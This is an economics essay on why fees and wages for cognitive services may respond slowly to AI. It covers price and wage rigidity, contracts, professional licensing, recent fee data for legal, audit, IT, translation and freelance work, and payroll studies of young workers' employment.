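When AI takes over some of a firm's work, price rigidity, contracts and licensing can keep the firm's clients paying the old price for months or years. Economists have measured price rigidity in great detail, mostly because central banks need to know how quickly prices respond to interest rates. The evidence on contracts and licensing is less complete.

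### How often service prices change

To calculate inflation, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics repeatedly collects the prices of the same items from the same sellers, such as one haircut at one salon. These records show how long each price lasted. The Minneapolis Fed's *What's Sticky, What's Not and Why* cites an early count by the economists Mark Bils and Peter Klenow, which put the median duration for 1995 to 1997 at 7.8 months for services and 3.2 months for goods. Prices in medical care, which covers both drugs and doctors' services, changed only every 14.9 months.

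Figures for 1998 to 2005 suggest an even longer wait between price changes. Excluding travel and temporary sales, the typical consumer service had a 6.1% chance of changing price in any month, or about one change every 16 months. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from travel, since airlines and hotels change their prices frequently.

The Bureau's producer prices are a better guide to what a company pays its lawyers, because they include what firms charge other businesses. *How Rigid Are Producer Prices?* (Goldberg and Hellerstein, 2009) uses these records from 1987 to 2008. The typical service price had an 11.9% chance of changing each month and lasted about six months. Large service firms changed prices about every six months and small ones about every nine.

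Suppose that a model able to do the work goes on sale, and that each seller takes account of it the next time it changes its price. If the chance of a change is f every month, the share of prices that have not yet responded after t months is (1−f)^t:

| Months since the model went on sale | Consumer services (f = 6.1%) | Producer services (f = 11.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 68% |
| 6 | 69% | 47% |
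| 12 | 47% | 22% |
| 24 | 22% | 5% |

If the fast phase of a takeoff lasted a year, between a fifth and a half of service prices would not have changed by the end of it. This estimate is crude because it treats every service as typical. Many professional firms also revise their rates on a fixed date, so if a firm sets rates each January, they would not reflect a model released in February for eleven months.

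The calculation is also generous, because it counts any price change as a response to AI, and most changes are increases. Among consumer services, 79% of price changes from 1998 to 2005 were increases. Goldberg and Hellerstein found that the typical monthly chance of a price cut was 3.6% for the largest third of service firms, 2.4% for the middle third and zero for the smallest third. The Bureau follows an item for about six years on average, so a typical small service firm evidently went years without cutting its price. When small firms did cut, the typical cut was 7.8%, larger than their typical increase. An observer of small accountancy practices might therefore see no price cuts for a long time and then a few abrupt ones.

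A firm that doesn't want to cut its fee can freeze it and let inflation reduce its real value. If AI lowers the fee that clients would accept by 20%, and other prices rise by 3% a year, a frozen fee takes about seven and a half years to fall that far in real terms. A fee survey would show no change in dollars during those years, although anyone who looked for annual increases would notice that they were missing.

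These durations come mostly from calm years, which is the best reason to distrust them. Montag and Villar (2026), in *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.*, found that the typical frequency of price changes more than doubled in 2022, when inflation reached 9%. A standard model in which firms pay a small fixed cost whenever they change a price predicted that the monthly frequency would rise by a few percentage points, but it rose by more than ten. A big enough shock can evidently make firms change prices much more often than they did in calm years.

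It is doubtful how far this applies to AI, because the extra price changes of 2022 were mainly increases, made when almost every firm faced higher costs. A firm whose costs have risen loses money every month it delays raising prices, whereas a firm whose costs have fallen makes more money by delaying a cut, until a competitor undercuts it. Prices might therefore fall quickly for freelance translation, where a client can compare twenty sellers in an afternoon, and slowly for legal work in a town with two law firms.

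Better technology has not made prices more flexible overall. Cotton and Garga, in *The Price-change Statistics We've Weighted For*, compared 1978 with 2024. Changes in how often individual products are repriced would have raised the average monthly frequency of price changes by 5.6 percentage points. But consumers now spend more of their money on services, whose prices rarely change, and such shifts in spending lowered the average by 4.7 points.

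These statistics could also miss an important response to AI. Montag and Villar follow the usual practice of dropping cases in which a seller replaces one product with another. If a law firm stopped selling leases by the hour and began selling AI-drafted leases for a fixed sum, that change might not count. Outside researchers can't easily check, because the Bureau indefinitely suspended their access to the consumer price records in 2024, according to Cotton and Garga.

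### How rarely employers cut pay

Wages are even slower to fall than prices. In *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments*, Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz (2019) used 2008 to 2016 records from ADP, a company that processed the pay of about one in eight American workers. The records separate base pay (the contractual salary or hourly rate) from bonuses. Earlier studies often relied on what people remembered earning, and small errors in those reports can look like pay cuts.

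| Group | Share whose pay fell over a year |
|---|---|
| Hourly workers who kept their job, base pay | 1.8% |
| Salaried workers who kept their job, base pay | 3.6% |
| All workers who kept their job, base pay | 2.4% |
| The same workers, with bonuses included | 16% |
| Workers who changed jobs, base pay | 38% |
| Everyone, base pay | 9% |

About a third of workers who kept their job had the same base pay as a year earlier, and nearly all the others got a raise. The typical base wage stayed the same for about six quarters. Even during the Great Recession, only 6.6% of salaried workers had their base pay cut. Manufacturers, builders and shrinking firms cut base pay more often than others.

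Pay falls mainly when people change jobs, so a profession's average wage could fall faster than the wages of people who stay in their jobs. If AI led law firms to lay off associates, many of them would probably accept lower pay elsewhere. Those who remained lawyers would bring down the profession's average wage even if no firm cut a salary, but data on lawyers' pay would not include the losses of those who moved to other occupations.

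Employers can also lower pay by cutting bonuses. Bonuses made up about 3% of a typical worker's annual earnings, but 10% for someone at the 95th percentile of base pay and 16% at the 99th. A firm that cancelled its bonuses could cut a well-paid lawyer's income by a tenth without changing her salary. But employers didn't do this in the Great Recession, when both the chance of getting a bonus and its size stayed roughly the same.

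The pandemic recession was an exception to this picture. *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession* (Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues, 2021) found that employers made as many pay cuts in three months of 2020 as in the whole of the Great Recession. The cuts fell mostly on high earners, who include many of the people who sell cognitive services. So employers can cut professional salaries quickly when they are frightened enough. However, the cuts were fairly short-lived and were concentrated in firms that were also losing many staff, which suggests that employers did not cut pay to save jobs. After an AI shock, employers would not expect the old demand to return, so they might be readier to cut pay permanently, or to eliminate jobs instead.

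*Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (Hazell and Taska, 2023) tested whether employers who won't cut the pay of existing staff will still offer new recruits less. It used online job advertisements from January 2010 to June 2020, comparing successive advertisements for the same job title at the same workplace. The advertised wage typically changed once every five or six quarters, and rises were four times as common as cuts. Advertised wages rose strongly when unemployment in a state fell, but they did not fall when unemployment rose.

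The average wage of all new recruits shows no such pattern, because the mix of jobs keeps changing. Suppose a consultancy hires ten graduates at $80,000 and five experienced people at $160,000, an average of about $107,000. The next year, AI does most of the graduates' work, and the firm hires two graduates and five experienced people at the same salaries. The average rises 29%, to about $137,000, which a newspaper could misreport as a rise in consultants' starting pay.

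Hazell and Taska's sample is only 0.8% of American vacancies, since few advertisements state an exact wage and recur over several quarters. Recruits may also negotiate a different wage from the one advertised, although Hazell and Taska found the same downward rigidity in occupations where negotiation is rare. The only big downturn in their data is the start of the pandemic. Their result is fairly good evidence that starting salaries resist an ordinary fall in demand, but much weaker evidence about a fall that everyone expects to be permanent.

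Teamsters' relative pay dropped suddenly at a time of rapid inflation, so the drop doesn't prove that wages can collapse quickly. When other people's wages are rising fast, a group's relative pay can fall a long way without any employer cutting a wage. At 3% inflation, a similar fall would probably take years.

### What contracts fix and what they leave open

Goldberg and Hellerstein found that American firms conducted about a third of their transactions under contract, for services as well as goods. Prices under medium- and long-term contracts were slightly more rigid than others, but the size of the firm mattered much more. Contracts may be more rigid than this suggests, however. If a contract raises the price by 3% every January, the records show a price that changes every year, but the buyer gets no benefit when AI halves the seller's costs.

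How soon a contract can respond depends partly on when it ends. Large IT outsourcing contracts commonly last somewhere between three and seven years. Companies that keep a panel of approved law firms often review it every two or three years. Auditors usually agree their fee afresh each year. If contracts of each length started at evenly spread dates, these shares would come up for renewal during a takeoff:

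| Length of contract | Ends within 3 months | Ends within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 3 years | 8% | 33% |
| 1 year | 25% | 100% |

An annual audit contract lets the client bargain every year, but many don't. Changing auditors is expensive because the new firm has to learn the business, and some companies have kept the same auditor for decades. European Union rules generally require listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, or after up to twenty if they hold a competitive tender. American rules require only that the partner in charge of a listed company's audit change every five years.

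Many long contracts also allow the price to change before they end. An indexation clause raises the price in line with inflation or wages. A benchmarking clause lets the client compare the price with the market, usually through an outside consultant, and ask for a reduction if it is too high. Outsourcing suppliers also often promise fixed annual savings, which they have to deliver whether or not they use AI. Benchmarking can pass AI savings on to a client only after other clients' prices have fallen, so if every existing contract relies on it, the first reduction has to come from a new contract.

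While a contract's price is fixed, any savings from AI go to the supplier as profit unless the contract shares them with the client. A supplier might run a client's accounts department for $10 million a year and spend $8.5 million doing it. If AI cuts its costs to $6 million in the second year of a five-year contract, the price stays at $10 million and the supplier's profit rises from $1.5 million to $4 million. A clause that gave the client half of any such saving would cut the price to $8.75 million. Without one, the saving would appear in the supplier's accounts years before it affected its prices. Listed companies publish their accounts every quarter, so investors might notice higher margins at outsourcing firms while buyers were still paying the old price.

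When AI speeds up work billed by the hour, the hourly rate can stay the same while the client pays for fewer hours. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent, including time spent instructing an AI tool and checking its work. If drafting a document used to take four hours at $400 an hour and now takes one, the bill should fall from $1,600 to $400. The committee added that it may be unreasonable to charge the old flat fee for work that AI has made much quicker. The opinion is only advisory, and clients rarely know how long the work took, but they can cite it when arguing for a lower bill.

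A law firm that uses AI to finish work faster can raise its hourly rate or move to fixed fees, which let it keep more of the saving. Either would make legal fees harder to interpret, since a higher hourly rate could mean that lawyers were scarcer or only that they finished more work per hour.

Buyers who expect prices to fall will also ask for shorter contracts or the right to cancel. Contract length could therefore change before prices do, although the change would show only what buyers expect.

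### What only a licensed person may do

Estimates of the share of American workers who need a licence for their job range from about a fifth to nearly three in ten, partly because surveys word the question differently. Licensing is common in medicine, law, teaching, hairdressing and plumbing, but it doesn't protect most of the cognitive work that AI does best. Translators, programmers, market analysts and copywriters generally don't need a licence, and in most American states anyone may charge for preparing a tax return. So if programmers' fees stay flat, licensing can't be the reason.

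American states require a law licence to represent others in court or to advise them on their particular legal situation. Companies may sell blank forms and general information without one, and people may represent themselves and ask a chatbot what to write. England reserves a few activities for authorised people, such as conducting litigation, speaking in the higher courts and preparing certain property documents, but lets anyone sell ordinary legal advice.

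This difference allows a rough test. If licensing is the main reason lawyers' fees stay high, fees for ordinary advice should fall earlier in England than in the United States, while litigation fees should stay high in both. If advice fees stay flat in both countries, habit, trust or slow adoption is a more likely cause.

In medicine, the law restricts who may diagnose, treat and especially prescribe. Software may suggest a drug, but a licensed clinician ordinarily has to order it. There have been exceptions since at least 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that screens diabetic patients for eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinics could use it without a specialist on the premises.

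Auditing is perhaps the clearest case. A listed American company has to publish accounts audited by an independent registered firm, which signs the opinion and discloses which partner led the work. Software can test every transaction in the ledger but cannot issue the opinion.

In 2025 and 2026, some rules for AI became looser and others became stricter. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering AI therapy. Licensed therapists in the state may still use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with their clients. Nevada also restricted AI mental health care that year. A California law forbids AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is behind their advice.

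In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. The pilot doesn't cover controlled drugs, and doctors check the early renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would allow AI to prescribe more widely, with the approval of the state and the Food and Drug Administration. In England, the regulator of solicitors authorised Garfield AI in May 2025 as a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. Solicitors remain responsible for what it produces.

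| Field | What an unlicensed system may not do | What AI may already do |
|---|---|---|
| Law (US states) | represent a client, or advise one on a particular case | draft for a lawyer, or help people who represent themselves |
| Medicine | prescribe, outside trials such as Utah's | suggest, summarise, and carry out a few authorised kinds of screening |
| Therapy (Illinois) | conduct therapy or make treatment decisions | administrative work for a licensed therapist |
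| Audit | issue the opinion | test transactions and prepare the file |

These rules are likely to change too slowly to keep up with a fast takeoff. The Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, so a law in force when a takeoff began could easily still be in force when its fast phase ended. Utah avoided this problem because its legislature had already let a state office relax rules for companies that test AI. Other states could do the same, but each office would still have to approve one product and one task at a time.

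### Getting round a licence

When work needs a licensed person's signature, the signer often does only a small part of it. An audit might take a partner 20 hours at $500 an hour and junior staff 180 hours at $150, for a total of $37,000. Most of the juniors don't need a licence, because they work under the partner's supervision. If AI takes over two-thirds of their hours and the partner spends ten more hours checking, the labor costs $24,000, or 35% less. The partner earns 50% more from the job, and the juniors lose 120 hours of work.

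Whether the client pays less depends on competition and on the contract, but the firm can recruit fewer juniors either way. Licensing could therefore keep professional fees steady while entry-level jobs disappeared, and someone who watched only the fees would conclude that the law had protected the profession.

A licensed person's fee can fall even if every licensing rule stays in place. Suppose a town buys 100 hours of legal work a week, a lawyer must approve every document, and AI cuts the time for each from four hours to one. The law still guarantees lawyers 25 hours of work, but they have to compete for those hours, so their fee can fall. A licence holds up the fee only if it also keeps licensed people scarce, and some states are loosening the requirements for a licence. In 2025 several, Ohio among the first, decided to let accountants qualify without a fifth year of university if they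 have more work experience.

Clients can also stop buying. A company that used to send routine contracts to an outside law firm can have its in-house lawyer draft them with AI, which licensing rules allow because she has a licence. The outside firm may lose this work without changing its rates, as may bookkeepers whose clients switch to AI.

A company cannot do the same for audits, because the audit opinion has to come from outside. It can use AI to give the auditor cleaner records, which should reduce the hours the auditor needs.

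## Observed fees for legal, audit, translation, freelance and IT work

If licences and contracts hold fees up, fees should have fallen first for sellers who have neither. The record since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 mostly fits this. Translators report lower incomes, buyers have cut their spending on freelancers, and some IT clients say they are winning discounts. Lawyers' fees have risen. Audit fees rose through 2025 and were about flat in early 2026.

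| Market, from least to most protected | What protects the sellers | Price | Total spending or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance platforms | almost nothing | slightly down in early studies, uncertain since | down |
| Translation | long relationships with some clients | down, by translators' own accounts | down |
| IT services and consulting | long contracts, knowledge of the client's systems | down on some projects | up 8% in 2026 |
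| Law | a licence for much of the work | up about 6% in the year to October 2026 | strong, with profits rising |
| Audit | a licence, and a legal duty on many companies to buy | up through 2025, flat in early 2026 | record total in the US in 2025 |

Evidence on fees is worst for freelance work and translation, where prices probably fell most. Researchers mostly have job counts, spending totals and surveys for these fields, whereas the US government publishes monthly price indexes for legal and accounting services.

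### Freelance platforms

Ramp's *AI's first substitution* explains that freelancers would be the first to lose work because clients owe them no severance pay and can let a contract lapse.

The first studies compared trades more and less exposed to AI on the same platforms. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed trades got about 2% fewer jobs per month and earned about 5% less. Earnings per job therefore fell by about 3%, because either rates dropped or jobs got smaller. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to jobs that need manual skills.

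At the same time, the pandemic boom in remote work was ending, interest rates were rising, and technology firms were cutting their budgets. Comparing trades removes some of these effects, but not all of them if technology firms buy an unusually large amount of writing and coding.

In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens of Ramp tracked spending by firms that had hired through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had used the marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

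Some of this would have happened without AI, because the sample leaves out firms that started hiring freelancers later. If 6% of the remaining firms stopped each quarter for ordinary reasons, such as finishing a project, 52% would have stopped after three years. Ramp's data come from cards and invoices, so a firm that put its freelance designer on the payroll would look the same as one that replaced the designer with a chatbot.

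Stevens tries to deal with this by comparing the firms that had relied most on freelancers with those that had relied on them least. By late 2025 the marketplaces' share had dropped by 15 percentage points more among the heavy users, and AI's share had risen by 0.8 points more. He estimates that for each dollar the heavy users cut from freelancers, they spent only three cents more on AI. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, and his estimate for the next group of firms is thirty cents, so the ratio is very uncertain. He also warns that the heavy users' spending was already unusual before ChatGPT. Firms that happened to be spending a lot on freelancers in early 2022 would probably have spent less later anyway.

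Even a reliable ratio would not be a price comparison, because it leaves out the time employees spend writing prompts and checking the results, AI bought from Google or Microsoft, and work that the firm stopped doing. It also doesn't show what the remaining freelancers charge. The PYMNTS survey doesn't show this either, because it counted clients' requests for lower rates, and some freelancers may have refused.

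The evidence is clearer on timing than on price. Total spending on the marketplaces had begun to shrink by the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release and more than a year before the date METR gives for the start of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Translation

In an earlier study that Stevens reviews, Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or grew. These figures measure the work offered, so they don't show how the rate per word changed.

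The best-known evidence on incomes is a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers and literary translators. Of the translators who answered, 36% said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. The union campaigns for limits on AI, and members who had lost work were probably more likely to answer.

Lower income is stronger evidence than a lower rate per word, because a translator who corrects machine drafts twice as fast as she used to translate earns the same per hour if her rate per word halves. When translators say they earn less, either they have less work or their rates have fallen faster than their speed has risen.

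Machine translation had been weakening the translation market for years before ChatGPT. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that between 2010 and 2023, translators' employment grew more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. AI caused that slowdown too, but machine translation could not help with AI research.

### IT services and consulting

IT firms and consultants don't need a licence, but their contracts can last for years, and replacing them mid-project is risky. *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the Financial Times) describes companies around the world demanding lower fees or taking work back in-house.

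Greg Meyers, technology chief of the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, said the cost of the technical support that consulting firms often provide was "collapsing". The company has pushed its advisers towards fixed prices or fees that depend on results, and Meyers doesn't mind if their profits rise as long as the company gets a share of the savings. It is also ending contracts with outside firms that used to monitor its computer security, since AI now does much of that work.

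Companies disagree about how much prices have fallen. The software company SAP says that planned changes to its products will cut customers' spending on outside consultants by up to 50%, but it benefits if customers think its software will be cheap to install. Aiman Ezzat, who runs the consulting group Capgemini, doesn't see a 50% cut, but he has a strong reason to reassure investors because Capgemini's shares fell by 31% in the first eight months of 2026. His concessions are therefore more credible than his doubts about SAP's figure. He accepts that Capgemini has made SAP installations cheaper and faster, and he calls falling prices a fact of life in his business.

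Ezzat also gives the best non-AI explanation for them. He says Capgemini would need three or four times as many staff if it still worked as it did twenty years ago. That amounts to a productivity gain of 6% or 7% a year, mostly from moving work to cheaper countries and standardising it. If competition made firms pass most of this gain on to clients, the price of a given project was already falling by several percent a year before language models existed. The price would have to fall faster than that to be evidence of AI.

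Total spending has not fallen. The research firm Source Global expects clients to spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, 8% more than in 2025. Spending could rise by 8% even if the price of a typical project fell by 10%, as long as clients bought 20% more projects. Much of the growth comes from clients who want advice on using AI. British American Tobacco, for example, is outsourcing 3,500 jobs to companies including Accenture as part of an AI-focused savings programme.

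UniCredit, an Italian bank, spent 24% less on outside consultants in the first half of 2026, and Société Générale in France spent 9% less. Both figures combine price with quantity, and banks cut consulting budgets for many reasons. Source Global also found that 55% of clients planned to use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) more over the next year, down from 80% a year earlier.

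Mint's *Smart bots, big bills* reports that large Indian companies expected AI to lower the biggest consulting firms' rates, but the firms refused to cut them. The firms say they put their savings on junior analysts into technology, training and more of their senior partners' time, partly because clients worried about AI inventing facts want experts involved. This could well be true, but a firm that was keeping the savings would say the same. The report also describes research that used to take weeks and now takes a few hours, so the extra costs would have to be very large to use up the whole gain.

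### Law

American law firms raised their hourly rates by an average of 7.3% in 2025, according to the annual market report by Thomson Reuters and Georgetown Law, cited in *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt*, an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid. Lawyers at the hundred largest firms now charge more than $1,000 an hour on average. Lawyers took up AI over roughly the same period. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share using it rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, and it is surely higher now.

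Official figures also show legal fees rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* put legal services at 192.1 in October 2025, and a nearly identical series from the bureau stood at 204.2 in October 2026, about 6.3% higher. The bureau's *Producer Price Indexes* (2026) reports that producer prices in general rose by 4.7% in the year to July, so legal fees have probably risen even after inflation.

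The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index* tables for law firms divide the increase by type of work:

| Type of legal work | Change, December 2025 to January 2026 | Change, March 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil negligence | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Business and commercial | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| Real estate | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Labor and employment | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| Wills, estate planning and probate | 3.2% | 3.6% |
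| All legal services | 4.7% | 7.5% |

Fees for wills rose least. AI could be the reason, since wills for private clients are often fairly standard and anyone can ask a chatbot to draft a simple one. But the firms that write wills are mostly small, and small firms change their prices less often. The index for wills did not change between February and December 2025, then rose in January 2026.

More than half of the year's increase came in January, when many firms set their new rates. The index has barely changed since then, and the October 2026 figure was almost the same as June's. If a model released in spring 2026 has made legal work cheaper, the January 2027 index will be the first good chance to see it. The Bureau didn't publish the January 2026 figure until late February.

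A 7.3% higher rate leaves a client's bill unchanged if the lawyer needs 6.8% fewer hours for the same job. Thomson Reuters calculates that AI could free almost 240 hours a year for each lawyer. A lawyer who bills 1,800 hours would then have to charge 15% more per hour to earn the same, unless she filled the time with other work. AI could therefore be one cause of the higher rates, although strong demand and general inflation are simpler explanations. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to law firms, so it has an interest in large estimates of the time they save.

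Juro, a legal-technology company, asked a little over 130 in-house lawyers in Europe and the United States about their outside firms. Of these, 84% had seen no noticeable reduction in fees or billed hours, and one in ten said costs had gone up, though 79% thought clients should pay less when AI speeds up the work. Juro profits when companies decide to do more legal work themselves, so it has reason to publicise complaints about outside firms, but in-house lawyers would also be the people most likely to notice a smaller bill.

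Juro's respondents are badly placed to demand a discount, because only 7% said their law firms had been open about bringing in AI tools, and almost four in ten suspected that their firms were using AI without telling them. The largest buyers can push harder, and Realtid reported in autumn 2026 that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi were demanding AI discounts from their law firms. Nearly half of Juro's respondents also thought AI would let them bring in-house between 11% and 25% of the work they now outsource.

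### Audit

The most discussed fee cut of the period was for the audit of KPMG's international body. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), also a Financial Times report, says that the body told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, that AI should make the work cheaper, and threatened to leave unless the fee was cut significantly. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025. The cut was probably a little larger in pounds, the currency of the bill, because the pound was stronger in 2025.

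KPMG also argued that its accounts were not very complicated and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew them well enough to work faster. Ordinary bargaining can cut fees as much without any mention of AI. FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, a survey by the research arm of an association of finance executives, describes a company that invited competing bids, stayed with its auditor and still got 25% to 30% off. The KPMG case shows that AI has become an argument in fee negotiations, but it can't show how much of the 14% cut was due to AI.

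Other companies' fees kept rising. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) reports that companies registered with the US securities regulator paid a record $18.7 billion for audits in the 2025 financial year. Their average payment to auditors for all services rose 7%, from $3.14 million to $3.36 million. Ideagen sells this kind of data, but companies have to disclose the fees, so the totals should be reliable.

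The average is easier to misread because the number of companies reporting fees fell to its lowest in twenty years. If 100 companies paid $3.14 million on average and five that paid $200,000 each stopped reporting, the average would rise by about 5% without any company's fee changing.

British audit fees have also risen. *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025), from the audit regulator, the FRC, puts the average fee for listed companies, banks and other public interest organisations at £1 million in 2024, up 7% in a year. Fees for local councils and similar bodies rose by 3.08% for 2025/26. Almost all of that was a 2.8% inflation increase guaranteed in the auditors' contracts, according to the *Summary of response to 2025/26 fee scale consultation* from PSAA, the company that appoints these auditors.

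The rise may have stopped in the United States in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) index for financial auditing rose 3.1% between May and September 2025. A related BLS series, the *Producer Price Index by Industry*, was 0.3% lower in May 2026 than in February, when the KPMG story appeared. The wider BLS accounting index fell 1.5% between January and May, and in the newest BLS figures, tax preparation cost the same in September as in May.

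Other producer prices were rising, so accountants' fees were falling relative to them, while lawyers' fees were rising faster. It is too early to attribute this to AI. The accounting index is not adjusted for the tax season, which ends in April, and a few months of flat prices are normal because accountants set many of their fees once a year.

KPMG was also an unusually well-informed client, because it knows how long an audit takes and which parts AI can do, while most finance chiefs don't. Those in the FERF survey were asking where their auditors' savings were going, but it is hard to bargain without an estimate of those savings.

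In a survey by the audit firm BDO, reported in the Journal of Accountancy, 97% of 210 finance leaders said they would pay more for an auditor that uses advanced technology. BDO has a commercial interest in that result, and the respondents did not have to act on their answers.

A cheaper competitor would push down established firms' fees more effectively than a complaint would. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, Ho says that Oath CPAs, a new firm built around AI, charges 25% less than traditional auditors. Ho is a former member of the American audit regulator's board and now works at Oath. Part of the saving comes from reorganising the work, since Oath connects directly to clients' accounting and banking systems to collect records that the clients' staff would otherwise have to prepare.

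Large companies may not switch to audit firms outside the Big Four. In Britain, 29 of the 350 largest listed companies changed their auditor in 2024, and all 29 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

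## Payroll and household data on pay and hiring

Outsiders can learn far more about what employers pay their staff than about what clients pay for a service, because every employer keeps payroll records. American records since late 2022 show that firms have hired fewer young people into occupations where AI can do a lot of the work, but that pay has hardly changed. Economists disagree about how much of the drop in hiring is due to AI, and an investment firm that studied wages found the opposite pattern.

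### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the payroll company whose data also showed that employers rarely cut base pay. The title refers to the birds miners once used to detect gas, and the three Stanford economists think young workers might give a similar early warning about AI.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), extending the records to June. They follow firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each task. Software developers and customer-service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are near the bottom. The researchers then count the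 workers of each age in each group every month.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11%, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The two most exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others.

The best-known number from the 2025 version is a 16% relative fall, in records up to September 2025. It is not comparable with the 19% because it came from a regression that removed changes affecting everyone at a firm. On the simpler measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data in 2026, the regression still pointed to a decline, but the size of that decline depended more on choices such as which firms to include.

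Older workers did much better, with the number aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations growing by about 10%. The totals show little disruption because of this growth and because young workers are a small share of the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only about 7% of it in 2022, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 workers per 100 among that 57% comes to just under 1% of all the jobs in the sample.

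The gap in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed occupations comes from hiring, because the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022 at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Chen's stress test of the economy also predicted a hiring freeze before any layoffs.

The best evidence that AI plays some part comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. Employment of young workers has fallen where users mostly hand tasks over. For each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, employment growth was lower by about 10 percentage points among workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points among those aged 26 to 30, and less than 1 point among those over 40. There is no such pattern where users mostly work with the model.

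### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed them for the drop in young workers' jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be little exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at about 18 percentage points. They admit that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods producers, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on software firms. The timing is more convincing evidence against the interest-rate explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

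Remote work spread through many of the same occupations shortly before generative AI did. Beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so a firm whose staff work from home might prefer experienced recruits. Lambert and Schindler found a much weaker link between AI exposure and jobs once they accounted for remote work. In the payroll records, the same adjustment reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations that require people to work on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings instead of payroll records. Remote work and AI may both have contributed, because firms that took up remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI.

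Adjusting for education makes the most difference. It halves the gap from 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance. It is hard to know whether to make this adjustment. If the pandemic left recent graduates badly prepared, education is a separate cause and the smaller gap is the right estimate. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, occupations with many graduates are losing jobs because of AI, and the adjustment hides part of the effect.

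The pandemic also distorted the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, and by the middle of that year their employment of young workers had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. A return to normal can explain at most 13 of those points, which leaves at least 17 for other causes.

The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. It has few firms with fewer than ten employees, so it misses most small law and accounting practices, and it leaves out freelance translators. From 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. But in professional, information and financial services, which include most of the firms that sell cognitive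 services, the gaps in the two sources are nearly the same, at 21 and 23 points. The two sources differ mainly in schools, health care and government.

The Stanford policy institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK since 2022. In a summary of their revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap.

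### What household surveys show

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effects on the whole workforce. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Researchers who worked on the lab's 2025 report explained for Brookings that large-scale automation should shrink the share of people in the jobs most exposed to AI and increase the share of the unemployed who come from those jobs, but neither had happened.

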